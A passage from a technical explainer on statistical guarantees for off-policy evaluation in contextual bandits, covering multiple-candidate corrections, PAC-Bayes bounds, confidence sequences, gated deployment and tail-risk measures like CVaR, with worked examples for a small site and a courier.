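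One remedy is a union bound. The chance that at least one of m bounds fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the analyst computes each bound with δ/m in place of δ. All m bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and so does the bound on whichever policy she picks. For LS this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). On the site's log, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 1/√1,000, the cost for A is:

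| Candidates | Lower bound on A's value | Records needed to keep it at 0.430 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.430 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.407 | 1,230 |
| 10 | 0.356 | 1,770 |
| 100 | 0.282 | 2,540 |
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 4,070 |

With 100 candidates, A no longer clears the baseline of 0.40. A larger λ of 0.05, fixed in advance, would raise its bound from 0.282 to 0.337, which is still too low. But the correction for multiple candidates grows only with the logarithm of their number, so two and a half times as much logged data is enough to offset a hundredfold increase in candidates. The union bound also adds up 100 separate chances of failure, even if the candidates are nearly identical and their bounds would mostly fail together.

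The other remedy is to compute the bound on records not used in the choice. The site could choose a policy on 500 records and compute its bound on the other 500, with no correction for the number of candidates. If the second half had the same proportions as the whole log, the bound on A would be 0.365. For the same λ, halving the log loosens the bound exactly as much as correcting for 1/δ candidates, which is 20 here. Splitting therefore gives a tighter bound when there are more than 20 candidates, but it leaves only half the records for choosing the policy.

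Both remedies can fail if the site trained some candidates on the same log. A policy chosen by searching over thousands of parameter settings counts as far more than one candidate, and dividing δ by the number of policies on the final list does not correct for that search.

### The selection experiment

Sakhi and colleagues tested policy selection on the 11 classification datasets from their tightness experiment, with 10 random seeds each, for 110 trials. The candidates were the faulty logging policy, a nearly ideal policy, and two policies trained on logged data, one with IPS and one with the self-normalised estimate. They trained those two on 20% of each dataset, used a separate 50% to choose among the four candidates, and measured the true values on the remaining 30%.

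| Selection by | Worse than logging policy | "Better" | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS estimate | 11 | 24 | 75 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 10 | 15 | 85 |
| Efron–Stein bound | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| Clipped empirical Bernstein bound | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Capped bound, L = 1 | 0 | 75 | 35 |
| IX bound | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| LS bound | 0 | 24 | 86 |

Sakhi and colleagues do not say where they count trials in which a method keeps the logging policy. These trials probably fall in the middle column, "better", because the logging policy is a candidate and there are only three outcomes. If so, a rule that ignored the data and always kept the logging policy would have the same row as the Efron–Stein bound. That bound was vacuous on average for three of the datasets (ecoli, arrhythmia and balance-scale), yet all 30 trials on them count as "better".

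The zeros in the first column are therefore easy to achieve, and LS stands out for combining them with 86 best choices. Zero failures in 110 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.7%, or more if trials on the same dataset tend to fail together.

The self-normalised estimate found the best policy almost as often as LS, so the advantage of LS comes from the 10 trials where the estimate picked a policy worse than the logging policy. All of these, and all 11 such trials for IPS, came from datasets with fewer than 1,500 examples. On the four largest datasets, neither estimate ever picked a policy worse than the logging policy. LS found the best policy in six more trials than IX, and these also came from small datasets, with fewer than 1,000 examples each.

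Small differences in tightness sometimes changed which policy was selected. On page-blocks, the average relative radius in the tightness experiment was 0.312 for LS, 0.371 for IX and 0.447 for the capped bound. Selecting with LS or IX gave the best policy in all ten trials, while selecting with the capped bound never did. This is probably because every candidate is compared with the logging policy, whose own bound is tight because all its weights are 1. The ideal policy is selected only if the gap between its bound and its true risk is smaller than its true advantage over the logging policy, so a slightly looser bound can change the selection.

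The choice of candidate policies can matter as much as the choice of bound. In an earlier experiment, Kuzborskij and colleagues chose among one ideal and two trained policies, leaving out the logging policy. On simulated data, their Efron–Stein bound picked the best policy in every trial, while each competing method failed at least once. On eight real datasets, policies chosen by the bound earned an average reward of 0.90 or 0.91, while those chosen by a doubly robust estimate earned between 0.21 and 0.91. In the later experiment, the same bound never picked the best policy, probably in part because a policy then had to beat the logging policy to be chosen. That experiment also added noise to the rewards.

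### What the guarantee requires

Sakhi and colleagues proved that selection by LS loses little if the log covers the best candidate well. Let π* be the best of m candidates and π̂ the one with the highest LS estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ λ S(π*) + 2 ln(2m/δ)/(λn)

where S(π*) is E[X²/(1 + λX)] for the best candidate, the quantity that limits the bias of LS. To see where the terms come from, write c for ln(2m/δ)/(λn). The LS estimate of any candidate is too high by at most c, and the estimate for π* is too low by at most λS(π*) + c. By the same steps as in the general argument for pessimism,

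V(π̂) ≥ LS(π̂) − c ≥ LS(π*) − c ≥ V(π*) − λS(π*) − 2c

The argument uses the limit on underestimation only for π*, so S for the other candidates never appears. A candidate with no overlap gets an LS estimate of 0 and is not chosen. One with very little overlap might get a few very large weights, but the logarithm reduces their effect. Poor overlap is therefore unlikely to lead to the choice of a bad policy, though it can cause a good one to be missed.

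The guarantee is weak when the log is small. With 20 candidates, the best of which is A at 0.60, and the λ that the paper recommends for selection, the guarantee limits the loss to 0.44 for 1,000 records and 0.07 for 100,000. It is stronger when the best candidate resembles the logging policy, because the weights, and therefore S, are smaller.

### Learning with a variance penalty

A learning algorithm searches infinitely many policies, so ln(m/δ) is infinite and the union bound fails. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) dealt with this by combining the empirical Bernstein bound with a covering number, which is the number of representative policies needed so that every policy in the class behaves almost like one of them. The covering number is the same for the whole class and does not affect the ranking. What remains is an objective that rewards a high estimate and penalises variance:

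maximise (average capped weighted reward) − k √(s²/n)

Here s² is the variance of the capped weighted rewards, and k sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 1 and no cap, A scores 0.60 − 0.075 = 0.525 on the site's log. Item B, with one rewarded record, has an estimate of 1.0 and a penalty of 1.0, so it scores 0. With two rewarded records, B would score 0.59 and beat A, so the penalty alone is not always enough. A cap of 32 would reduce B's score to 0.02.

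Covering numbers are often impossible to compute, which leaves the analyst with an objective to optimise but no usable guarantee. Kuzborskij and colleagues add that guarantees of this type tend to be conservative because they must hold for the worst policy in the class. Haddouche and Sakhi compared their LS methods with a variance-penalised method that updates its policy over several rounds. They found the variance-penalised method too conservative in the early rounds, when it had few records. However, it learned only from the latest batch, while the LS methods reused all earlier data, so the penalty may not be the only reason.

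### Distance from a reference policy

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid counting policies. The analyst treats a policy as a random mixture of fixed decision rules, each of which always takes the same action in a given context. A distribution Q over rules defines a policy: the probability of an action is the share of rules, weighted by Q, that choose it. Before seeing the data, she also fixes a reference distribution P, usually the one that reproduces the logging policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every Q at once:

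V(π_Q) ≥ (smoothed estimate for π_Q) − [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/(λn)

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from the reference P, and it replaces the count of candidates in the deduction. If P gives each of 100 candidates the same probability and Q puts everything on A, the divergence is ln 100, and the deduction is the same as under the union bound. If P had given A half of the total probability in advance, the divergence would be only ln 2, and the bound on A would be 0.407 instead of 0.282. If Q spreads its probability evenly over ten of the 100 equally likely candidates, the divergence is ln 10. The bound is valid even if P doesn't describe anyone's beliefs correctly, but a poor choice of P makes it looser.

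The proof extends the betting argument for LS. It assigns one gambler to each decision rule, who bets against that rule's true value, and divides a starting wealth of 1 among the gamblers according to P. Their total wealth averages 1, so it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Whenever it stays below 1/δ, a standard inequality limits the average logarithm of wealth under any Q to KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for every policy in the class at once, so the analyst can use the same records to choose a policy and to bound its risk.

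This argument needs an estimate that is linear in the policy, so that the estimate for a mixture is the average of the estimates for its rules. LS is not linear, and Sakhi and colleagues replace it with

LS-LIN estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) log(1 + λrᵢ/π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ))/λ

This equals LS for a policy that never randomises, but it loses much of LS's advantage for policies that do, because it damps records by their propensity alone, as IX does. In the example of the ten similar coats, each rewarded record counts as 4.5 instead of 8.7.

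### Guaranteed and actual improvement

Sakhi and colleagues then trained policies by directly optimising five PAC-Bayes bounds on four image datasets. They trained each logging policy on 5% of the training data and let it collect between 57,000 and 153,700 records. Five levels of randomness in the logging policy and ten seeds gave 200 scenarios. They measured improvement as a share of the gap between the logging policy's value and a perfect value of 1:

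| Bound optimised | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 7.78% | 29.44% |
| Clipped IPS | 14.48% | 28.13% |
| Clipped IPS with control variate | 21.28% | 33.64% |
| IX | 24.74% | 36.70% |
| LS-LIN | 26.31% | 36.76% |

Exponential smoothing raises each propensity to a power below 1, and a control variate is a correction that reduces variance. For a logging policy with a value of 0.40, the LS-LIN averages would correspond to a guaranteed value of 0.56 and an actual value of 0.62.

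Tighter bounds improved the guarantee more than the policy. LS-LIN's guarantee was 1.6 percentage points higher than IX's, but the learned policies were practically equal. Exponential smoothing had by far the weakest guarantee and still produced slightly better policies than clipped IPS. A loose bound can lead to a good policy if it is about equally loose for all the policies that the search compares. The tighter bound would matter to the site mainly if it needed a guarantee before deploying.

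### The cost of staying close to the logging policy

Pessimism favours policies that resemble the logging policy, and can therefore miss a much better one. Suppose the site also stocks item C, with a propensity of 0.01 and a true value of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for A. A typical log of 1,000 visits contains nine rewarded records of C, which gives an LS estimate of 0.41 for C against 0.52 for A. Choosing by LS picks C in only about a fifth of logs, while choosing by IPS picks it in about five out of six.

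A learned policy can fall short of the best one for reasons other than caution. Aouali found that with very many actions, the main obstacle is finding a good policy, not the accuracy of the estimates. On datasets with up to a million actions, objectives based on a weighted log-likelihood, which are easier to optimise, consistently beat more sophisticated estimators.

Pessimism can still be worthwhile when the log is poor. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) compared its pessimistic method with importance weighting, a direct method and a doubly robust method, all trained on the same logs. The pessimistic method's advantage was especially clear when overlap was weak or the model was wrong. The tests used simulated tasks and converted classification datasets, so they do not show how often a real log contains an item like C.

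A different definition of the worst case would also change the choice. Suppose the logged data imply that one action is worth between 0.4 and 0.5 and another between 0.3 and 0.9. The first has the better worst-case value. But it could be worse than the second by as much as 0.5, while the second could be worse than the first by at most 0.2, so an analyst who wants to limit her worst possible regret picks the second. Jiang and Xie give a similar example.

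Extreme caution can even erase the ranking, because all the poorly recorded actions tie if the analyst raises every negative lower bound to 0. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026), which also guards against changes in visitors and rewards, breaks such ties by comparing the original bounds. An action with an estimate of 0.5 and a deduction of 0.6 then beats one with an estimate of 0.1 and a deduction of 0.9, although neither has a useful guarantee.

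Pessimism does less harm with more data, if the new data include the neglected actions. With 10,000 records in the same proportions and λ = 1/√n, the LS estimate is 0.62 for C and 0.57 for A, so the site would choose C. But if the site deployed "always take A" after the first 1,000 visits, it would never switch to C, because its later logs would contain no records of C.

Learned policies that keep some randomness can escape this trap over several rounds of data collection. Haddouche and Sakhi started from a policy that guessed handwritten digits at random and penalised distance from that policy in every round. They kept the total number of records the same regardless of the number of rounds. The learned policy had a value of 0.674 after a single round, 0.758 with five rounds and 0.782 with ten, close to the maximum of 0.80 that the noise in the rewards allowed, and using a hundred rounds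 brought no further gain.

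## How does a bound become a decision to deploy?

To use a lower bound on a policy's value to decide whether to deploy it, someone must first choose what the policy has to beat and how often the decision rule may be wrong. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, gives a procedure in which the user sets these as a baseline and an error probability δ. The procedure returns either a policy or nothing, and the probability that it returns a policy with a lower value than the baseline is at most δ.

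### One search and one test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside one fifth of the records for searching and keep the rest for testing.
2. Search for a single candidate policy, using only the search records.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's value from the test records.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Only one policy ever meets the test records, so the bound needs no correction for the number of policies in the search.

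The policy with the highest self-normalised estimate may have little chance of passing the test, so the search also predicts the lower bound that the test records will give for each policy. It chooses the policy with the highest estimate among those predicted to pass. If none are predicted to pass, it chooses the one with the highest predicted bound.

With few records, the search tends to pick a candidate that looks certain to pass the test and then fails it. Thomas and colleagues reduce this overfitting by considering only mixtures of the old policy and a new one. If the two policies have equal shares and the old one takes some action with probability 0.4, the mixture takes it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the shares by cross-validation on the search records. On the mountain-car task, with the capped empirical Bernstein bound, the procedure could find an improvement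 from 400 runs with this restriction and from 900 without it.

For the small site, the split leaves 800 test records. If they have the usual proportions, 48 of them are rewarded records of A, and the LS bound with λ = 1/√800 is 0.411, which is above 0.40, so A passes. With 47 rewarded records, the bound would be just under 0.40, and the site would get "No Solution Found".

### What a refusal means

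If A is worth 0.60, only about 52% of test sets contain the 48 rewarded records it needs. The site would therefore refuse A almost half the time, even though A earns 50% more than the current policy. If A were worth exactly 0.40, the same as the current policy, the site would refuse it more than 99% of the time. A refusal is only about twice as likely when A is no improvement as when it is worth 0.60, so it is very weak evidence against A.

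The site could conclude that A is worse than the current policy only if the upper bound on A's value were below 0.40, but its log gives an upper bound of 0.746. The current policy stays in place because the evidence is insufficient, and more records may change the outcome.

Trying the runner-up on the same test records after a refusal counts as testing two candidates, so the site needs either fresh test records or a smaller δ for each attempt.

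### A marketing case

In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas and colleagues followed one decision from the first bound to deployment. They fitted a simulator to data from the website of a Fortune 50 company with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. A policy chooses between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times for each visitor, and the reward is the number of clicks. In the simulator, the old policy gets about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, which is 12% more.

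| Simulated visitors | 95% lower bound for the new policy | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million under the old policy | 0.077 | 0.7% |
| 5 million under the old policy | 0.0803 | 5.0% |
| The same 5 million, plus 1 million under the new policy | 0.081 | 5.9% |

(The paper prints the last bound as 0.81, evidently a misplaced decimal point.)

The new policy passed after 2 million visitors, with a relative radius of 0.105 against a limit of 0.110. Thomas and colleagues collected data from another 3 million anyway, because the small guaranteed improvement might not justify the overhead of deploying a new policy. In effect, they set their threshold above the baseline of 0.0765. A company can make this explicit by adding a margin to the baseline to cover the overhead of switching. If it required a 3% improvement, the threshold would be 0.0788, and the policy would fail at 2 million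 visitors and pass at 5 million.

Waiting also lost about 28,500 clicks, because 3 million more visitors got the old policy and the new one gets 0.0095 more clicks per visitor. But it raised the guaranteed improvement from under 1% to 5%.

### When the baseline is an estimate

In their experiments on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues used an estimate of the old policy's performance as the baseline. The guarantee therefore applies to that estimate, not to the old policy's true performance. The difference would hardly matter in the marketing case, because after 2 million visitors the standard error of the old policy's average is about 0.0002, if clicks are roughly independent. With a log of 1,000 visits, the difference can reverse the decision.

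The site's LS lower bound for A, 0.430, exceeds a known baseline of 0.40. But the 0.40 is an estimate from 400 rewards in 1,000 visits, so A's lower bound must exceed an upper bound on the logging policy's value. Hoeffding's 95% upper bound is 0.40 + √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.439, and A fails. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter upper bound of 0.426, and A passes. However, each bound may be wrong with probability 0.05, so the comparison has only 90% confidence. Using δ = 0.025 for each bound restores 95% confidence, but A's lower bound falls to 0.407 and the logging policy's exact upper bound rises to 0.431, so A fails.

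Comparing separate bounds is needlessly conservative. It allows for overestimating A's value while underestimating the logging policy's, even though both estimates use the same visits and every rewarded record of A raises both. The site can instead bound the difference directly with the adjusted LS bound from earlier, which uses wr − r. That bound put A's advantage at 0.035 or more, so A passes with the full 95% confidence. The estimated difference also has a slightly smaller standard error (0.072) than the estimate of A's value alone (0.075).

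Comparing two policies that have both never run is harder, because w₁r − w₂r can be hugely negative and the betting methods need a lower limit. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* solves this by using

w₁r − [1 − w₂(1 − r)]

If overlap is complete, this expression also averages to the difference between the two values, and it is never below −1. When policy 2 is the logging policy, w₂ is 1 and the expression reduces to w₁r − r.

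### Checking while the data arrive

An ordinary bound holds for one sample size, fixed in advance. If the site instead recalculates the bound every week and deploys A as soon as the bound passes, a false bound in any week can cause a mistake. With a normal approximation and δ = 0.05, ten equally spaced checks produce at least one false bound about 17% of the time, and if the checks never stop, a false bound is certain to occur eventually. The marketing case had a mild version of this problem, because Thomas and colleagues tried a second bound after the first disappointed them.

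They also proposed repeating the search and test after every batch of data, using the best approved policy to collect the next batch. This helps the search because better policies produce more relevant records. On the mountain-car task, with approximate bounds and 200 runs in total, a single search reached a return of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repeated searches reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

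But δ applies to each round separately, and the version they recommend reuses test records that have already influenced later candidates. In their experiments, the procedure never approved a bad policy on two of the three tasks and did so in under 0.6% of cases on the third. That is well below the permitted 5%, but their bounds were very loose, and a tighter bound would leave less margin for the error that reusing records can introduce.

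A confidence sequence removes the problem. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that satisfies

P( V(π) ≥ Lₜ for every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

An ordinary bound's guarantee applies to each t separately. The bounds in a confidence sequence all hold at once, so the analyst can stop whenever she likes and keep the highest bound so far, even if later ones are lower.

The gambler from earlier sections provides such a sequence. Suppose she bets against the claim that A is no better than the logging policy, with λ fixed at 0.032. Each rewarded record of A multiplies her wealth by 1.28, a reward on any other record multiplies it by 0.97, and visits without a reward leave it unchanged. If rewards arrive at the usual rate, her wealth reaches the threshold of 20 after about 730 visits. The 5% limit on false alarms holds across all visits together, so the site can check after each one and deploy A about 270 visits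 before the log reaches 1,000. It must not recalculate λ as 1/√n at each check, because that would replace the gambler with a new one each time.

### Gated deployment

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* turns this into a rule called gated deployment. While the old policy continues to serve visitors and collect data, the analyst tracks lower and upper bounds on the new policy's value minus the old one's. She deploys the new policy once the lower bound rises above 0, discards it once the upper bound falls below 0, and waits for more data until one of these happens. Unlike a result of "No Solution Found", this rule distinguishes bad policies from those for which the data are still inconclusive.

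The paper tests the rule on images of handwritten digits. The logging policy was a simple classifier that made a random choice 10% of the time, so no weight exceeded 100. The new policy was a better classifier, with a value about 0.17 higher. With δ = 0.01, the lower bound rose above 0 after an average of 657 records over five runs. An A/B test with a similar confidence sequence needed only 440 records, 220 for each policy.

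Which method loses fewer rewards depends on whether the new policy is better than the old one. Here it was better by 0.17 rewards per visit, so the gate lost about 657 × 0.17 = 112 rewards by serving the old policy for 657 visits, while the A/B test lost about 37. If the new policy had been worse by the same amount, the A/B test would still have lost about 37 rewards and the gate none. On these figures, the gate loses fewer rewards on average if more than about two-thirds of new policies are worse than the old one. The case for the gate is stronger if a bad policy does lasting harm. Real improvements are usually much smaller than 0.17, which makes both methods slower.

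The same logged data can be used to evaluate several candidates for deployment. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* describes a method that divides δ among the candidates and drops one once its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. In simulations, the method identified the best policy after about 80% of the planned sample when that policy's lead was 25% larger than planned for, and after 20–40% when the lead was two to three times larger.

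The paper also re-analyses an experiment in Kenya and Nigeria that compared eight ways to discourage 15,292 social media users from sharing misinformation. The method drops two of the eight after about 1,000 users and three more by about 13,000. The other three remain at the end, so a rule that required a single winner would never have deployed any of them.

These methods can be wrong if a policy's value changes over time. In a simulation from *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, the value shifted abruptly after 1,000 records, and the betting sequence stopped containing the true average. The paper offers another sequence that tracks the average value so far, however the value changes. But a decision to deploy depends on the policy's future value, which may differ from that average.

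### Choosing δ

A stricter δ costs less than one might expect, because the bound depends on its logarithm. For the site, with λ fixed at 0.032 and a known baseline of 0.40:

| δ | Lower bound on A's value after 1,000 visits | Visits until A passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.452 | 590 |
| 0.05 | 0.430 | 765 |
| 0.01 | 0.378 | 1,180 |
| 0.001 | 0.304 | 1,760 |

Reducing the error probability by a factor of 50, from 0.05 to 0.001, takes about 2.3 times as many visits. A shop that can undo a change within an hour has little reason to wait for the extra visits, while a hospital might. Both must choose the error probability before seeing the results. An analyst who settles on 0.05 after seeing that A passes at 0.05 but not at 0.01 has based the standard on the same data used to test A.

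δ is not the share of approved policies that turn out to be bad. Suppose a company tests 100 policies, of which only 5 are real improvements, and half of those 5 pass. If the other 95 each pass with probability 0.05, the company approves on average 2.5 good policies and 4.75 bad ones. A company that tests many weak ideas therefore needs a smaller δ than one that tests a few promising ones.

### After approval

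To limit possible losses, a site can release an approved policy to only some visitors at first. If it sends 10% of its traffic to "always take A" and A turns out to be worth only 0.20, the average reward during this stage falls from the old policy's 0.40 to 0.38, instead of to 0.20. A partial release is no easier to certify as an improvement, because its advantage over the old policy and the noise in the estimate of that advantage shrink in the same proportion.

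This stage improves the data because it raises the overall probability of showing A from 0.10 to 0.19. The weight of a record with A falls from 10 to about 5.3, so the site needs about half as many new records for the same precision. The site can continue a confidence sequence on the difference through this stage and withdraw A if the upper bound falls below 0, provided it keeps the old policy running for some visitors.

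In the marketing case, Thomas and colleagues deployed the new policy in the simulator and collected 1 million trajectories with it. The bound from all 6 million trajectories was 0.081, which they took as support for keeping the policy. The 1 million new trajectories needed no weights, and on their own they would probably have given a tighter bound of about 0.085, because the other 5 million were weighted and noisy.

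### Overlap gates and fallback policies

Some recent proposals add a separate check on the data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends two gates. The overlap gate comes first and requires an effective sample size of at least 200, a 99th-percentile weight of at most 30, and a test of how well the data cover the relevant features. The performance gate then requires an upper bound on the policy's distance from the best possible policy to be within a chosen tolerance.

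Steier illustrates this with a policy for moving around a 10 × 10 grid. A log of 5,000 random episodes has an effective sample size of only 74, so the policy fails the overlap gate. Adding 200 episodes raises the effective sample size to 312, and the policy passes. Its distance from the best policy is then at most 0.12, within the tolerance of 0.15. However, the 200 episodes come from running the new policy itself, with some random variation. This is harmless on a grid, but in a clinic it would mean treating patients with a policy that had just failed the overlap gate. The performance gate also does not compare the new policy with the current one. If the current policy were within 0.05 of the best, the approved policy could be worse than the one it replaces.

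Steier calls the thresholds practical defaults. A would fail the overlap gate because its effective sample size in the site's log is 100, even though the direct bound on the difference shows an improvement with 95% confidence. Bounds based on importance weights already loosen when overlap is poor, so a separate overlap gate is more useful when the estimate comes from a predictive model, whose error bars may not reflect missing data.

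*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the case where no new policy passes, and runs a reference policy instead. A language model writes rules for restocking a shop as readable code. At each update, the system replays the rules on recent demand and adopts one only if a confidence interval certifies it against the reference policy, which a manager can choose. The replay needs no importance weights, because the system can calculate from the recorded demand what any rule would have cost.

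The remaining risk is that future demand differs from the past, because the guarantee assumes that gains in the replay carry over. It also assumes that the intervals stay valid while the search generates new rules in response to earlier results. The system outperformed established restocking rules in 83% of comparisons on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data.

### Use in production

Published accounts of companies letting such a bound decide a release are hard to find. The closest is *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which describes systems that Adobe's research group was implementing to recommend advertisements, software tutorials, places to visit and edits. The paper states as a rule that a company should never deploy a policy that performs worse than the previous one. For the advertising system, the researchers used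 lower bounds during training to keep the best version so far, then evaluated the final policy on data from other visitors, who had been shown random advertisements.

Theocharous and colleagues also show that the choice of reward can decide which policy passes. A car maker's website could offer every visitor a discount immediately, or it could first show a finance offer and a service deal over several visits. The slower approach may get fewer clicks per visit but more clicks per visitor. A bound on clicks per visit would favour the immediate discount, even if the company would earn more from the slower approach, so they measure clicks per visitor. They present the bound as information for a business manager, who decides whether to deploy the policy.

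## Does a bound on average risk protect against rare bad outcomes?

A bound on average risk protects only weakly against rare bad outcomes, because a policy with a good average can still produce a few terrible ones. So far, "worst case" has meant the worst average compatible with the log. It can also mean the worst outcomes a policy produces when it runs. More records bring the worst compatible average closer to the true one, but they don't improve results for the 1% of visitors with the worst outcomes.

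If the only outcomes are a click and no click, the average determines how many visitors get each. But when some outcomes are much worse than others, the average doesn't show how often the worst ones occur. Suppose the site also chooses a courier for each order, and the outcome is the delivery time. The steady courier always takes 3 days. The fast courier takes 2 days for 98% of parcels but mislays the other 2%, which arrive after 52 days. Its average is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 52 = 3 days, the same as the steady courier's.

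The bounds from earlier sections leave a wider margin for the fast courier because its delivery times vary more. But that margin accounts only for sampling error, so it shrinks to zero as the log grows, and the bounds for both couriers approach 3 days.

A bound on the average does limit the tail a little. Delivery times can't be negative, so if they average at most 3 days, then by Markov's inequality again, at most 3/30 = 10% of parcels can take 30 days or more. To lower that limit to 1% by the same argument, the site would need an average of at most 0.3 days.

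### Quantiles and the average of the worst cases

Two common measures describe the tail directly. The p-quantile, Q_p, is the smallest number t such that at least a share p of outcomes are t or less. Financial analysts call it the value at risk. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst share u = 1 − p of outcomes. If Y is the outcome, with higher values being worse, then

CVaR_p = Q_p + E[max(Y − Q_p, 0)] / u

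| Delivery time in days | Steady courier | Fast courier |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 7 |
| 95th percentile | 3 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 3 | 52 |
| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | 3 | 22 |

The fast courier looks better at the 95th percentile because fewer than 5% of its parcels go missing. Its 95th percentile would still be 2 days if those parcels never arrived. CVaR includes them because it averages over the worst 5% of parcels. These are the 2% that take 52 days and another 3% that take 2 days, so the CVaR is (0.02 × 52 + 0.03 × 2)/0.05 = 22 days.

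Besbes and Rieger (2026) point out in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* that if many outcomes equal the quantile, CVaR includes only enough of them to fill the tail. Here, averaging every outcome at or above the 95th percentile would mean averaging all the parcels, which gives 3 days again.

The tail share u is separate from the error probability δ. The statement "at most 1% of parcels take longer than 30 days, with 95% confidence" has u = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

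### Bounding the whole distribution

A log can supply bounds on many such measures at once. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate F(t), the share of outcomes that would be t or less under the target policy. This is the IPS estimate with the reward replaced by an indicator, which is 1 if the outcome is at most t and 0 otherwise:

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ 1{Yᵢ ≤ t}, capped at 1

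They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the truth at every t simultaneously, where

ε = 4 w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2 √( 2 w₂ ln(4/δ)/n )

Here w_max is the largest possible weight and w₂ is the average squared weight. If the logging policy chose a courier for 10% of orders and the target policy always chooses that courier, w_max and w₂ both equal 10. With δ = 0.05, ε is then 0.77 for a log of 1,000 orders and 0.061 for 100,000.

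Many risk measures change by at most a constant L times the largest change in F, so an error of at most ε in F means an error of at most Lε in the measure. For outcomes between 0 and D, L is D for the average, 3D² for the variance and D/u for CVaR. These bounds all hold whenever the error in F is at most ε, so using several at once requires no extra correction.

Because of the factor 1/u, estimating CVaR takes many more records than estimating the average. If no delivery takes more than 60 days, 100,000 records determine the average to within 3.7 days. For the mean of the worst 5%, the margin is 73 days, which is longer than any delivery, because the band of 6.1 percentage points is wider than the 5% tail. Reducing the margin to 5 days would take about 20 million records.

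Quantiles have no such constant, because a tiny change in F can change them a lot. The fast courier's 98th percentile is 2 days, but if the courier mislaid 2.1% of parcels instead of 2%, that percentile would be 52 days. The site can still get a valid upper bound by finding where the lower edge of the band reaches p, but Huang and colleagues leave open how quickly that bound tightens with more data.

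*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* uses a similar band to choose a policy. It subtracts L times the band's width from each policy's estimated CVaR (of rewards, so higher is better) and picks the policy with the highest result. When a policy chooses an action that the logging policy would never have shown to a visitor, the method assumes the worst outcome for that visitor and widens the band by the share of such visitors in the log. A policy that chooses such actions for some visitors therefore gets a lower score instead of being ruled out.

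The paper concludes that learning with such risk measures has "no additional statistical cost" compared with learning to maximise the average. This is true of how fast the error shrinks as the log grows, but the guaranteed error also depends on L. For the worst 1% of outcomes, L is 100 times as large as for the average, so guaranteeing the same accuracy takes about 10,000 times as many records.

### Variance across visitors

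The variance of outcomes is another way to describe how much they differ between visitors. It is different from the variance of the weighted rewards, which appeared in the empirical Bernstein bound. On the site's log, the weighted rewards for action A have a variance of 5.65. A reward that is 1 with probability 0.60 and 0 otherwise has a variance of only 0.24, and the rest comes from the weights.

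Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, start from the identity

variance = E[wY²] − (E[wY])²

Squaring a single estimate of E[wY] would introduce squared weights and bias the result. The method therefore splits the log in half, estimates E[wY] on each half, and multiplies the two estimates. The upper bound on the variance is an upper bound on E[wY²] minus a lower bound on the square of E[wY]. In simulations of insulin dosing and product recommendation, these bounds were reliable but loose, while bootstrap bounds were again tighter but less reliable.

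Variance is a crude measure of harm, because a parcel that arrives unusually early raises it just as a late one does.

### Certifying that few outcomes exceed a budget

Operators concerned about late parcels may not need the whole distribution. They can set a limit τ, such as 30 days, and check whether the share of outcomes above τ is at most u, which is the same as checking whether the (1 − u)-quantile is at most τ. A bound on this share is also a bound on an average, because the share is the average of a loss that is 1 when the outcome exceeds τ and 0 otherwise.

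Rare outcomes are hard to bound because they leave few records. Suppose the site wants at most 1% of the visitors who see A to complain, and none of the 100 in its log did. If the true complaint rate were 2.9%, about 5% of such logs would still contain no complaints, so the log does not establish with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%. The site would need 299 records of A without a complaint, which would take about 3,000 visits to collect.

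Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, work out how many records a site needs when it also has to find a safe policy among several candidates. From a full log, the number is of order

W · u · ln(K/δ) / γ²

where

- W is the largest possible importance weight
- u is the permitted share of outcomes above the budget
- K is the number of candidate policies
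- δ is the permitted probability of certifying an unsafe policy
- γ is the safe policy's margin, so its true share above the budget is u − γ.

This follows from the same calculation as for the relative radius. If a policy always takes an action with propensity 1/W, the weighted cost has a mean square of about Wu. The sampling error is then about √(2Wu ln(K/δ)/n), and the site can certify the policy once the error falls below γ.

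If γ is a fixed fraction of u, the number of records required grows as 1/u, so certifying a limit of 0.1% takes ten times as many records as certifying 1%. This grows much more slowly than the 1/u² required by the band around the whole distribution. The band needs more records because it has the same width everywhere, even though the estimated share of rare outcomes has little noise.

### The cost of discarding over-budget records

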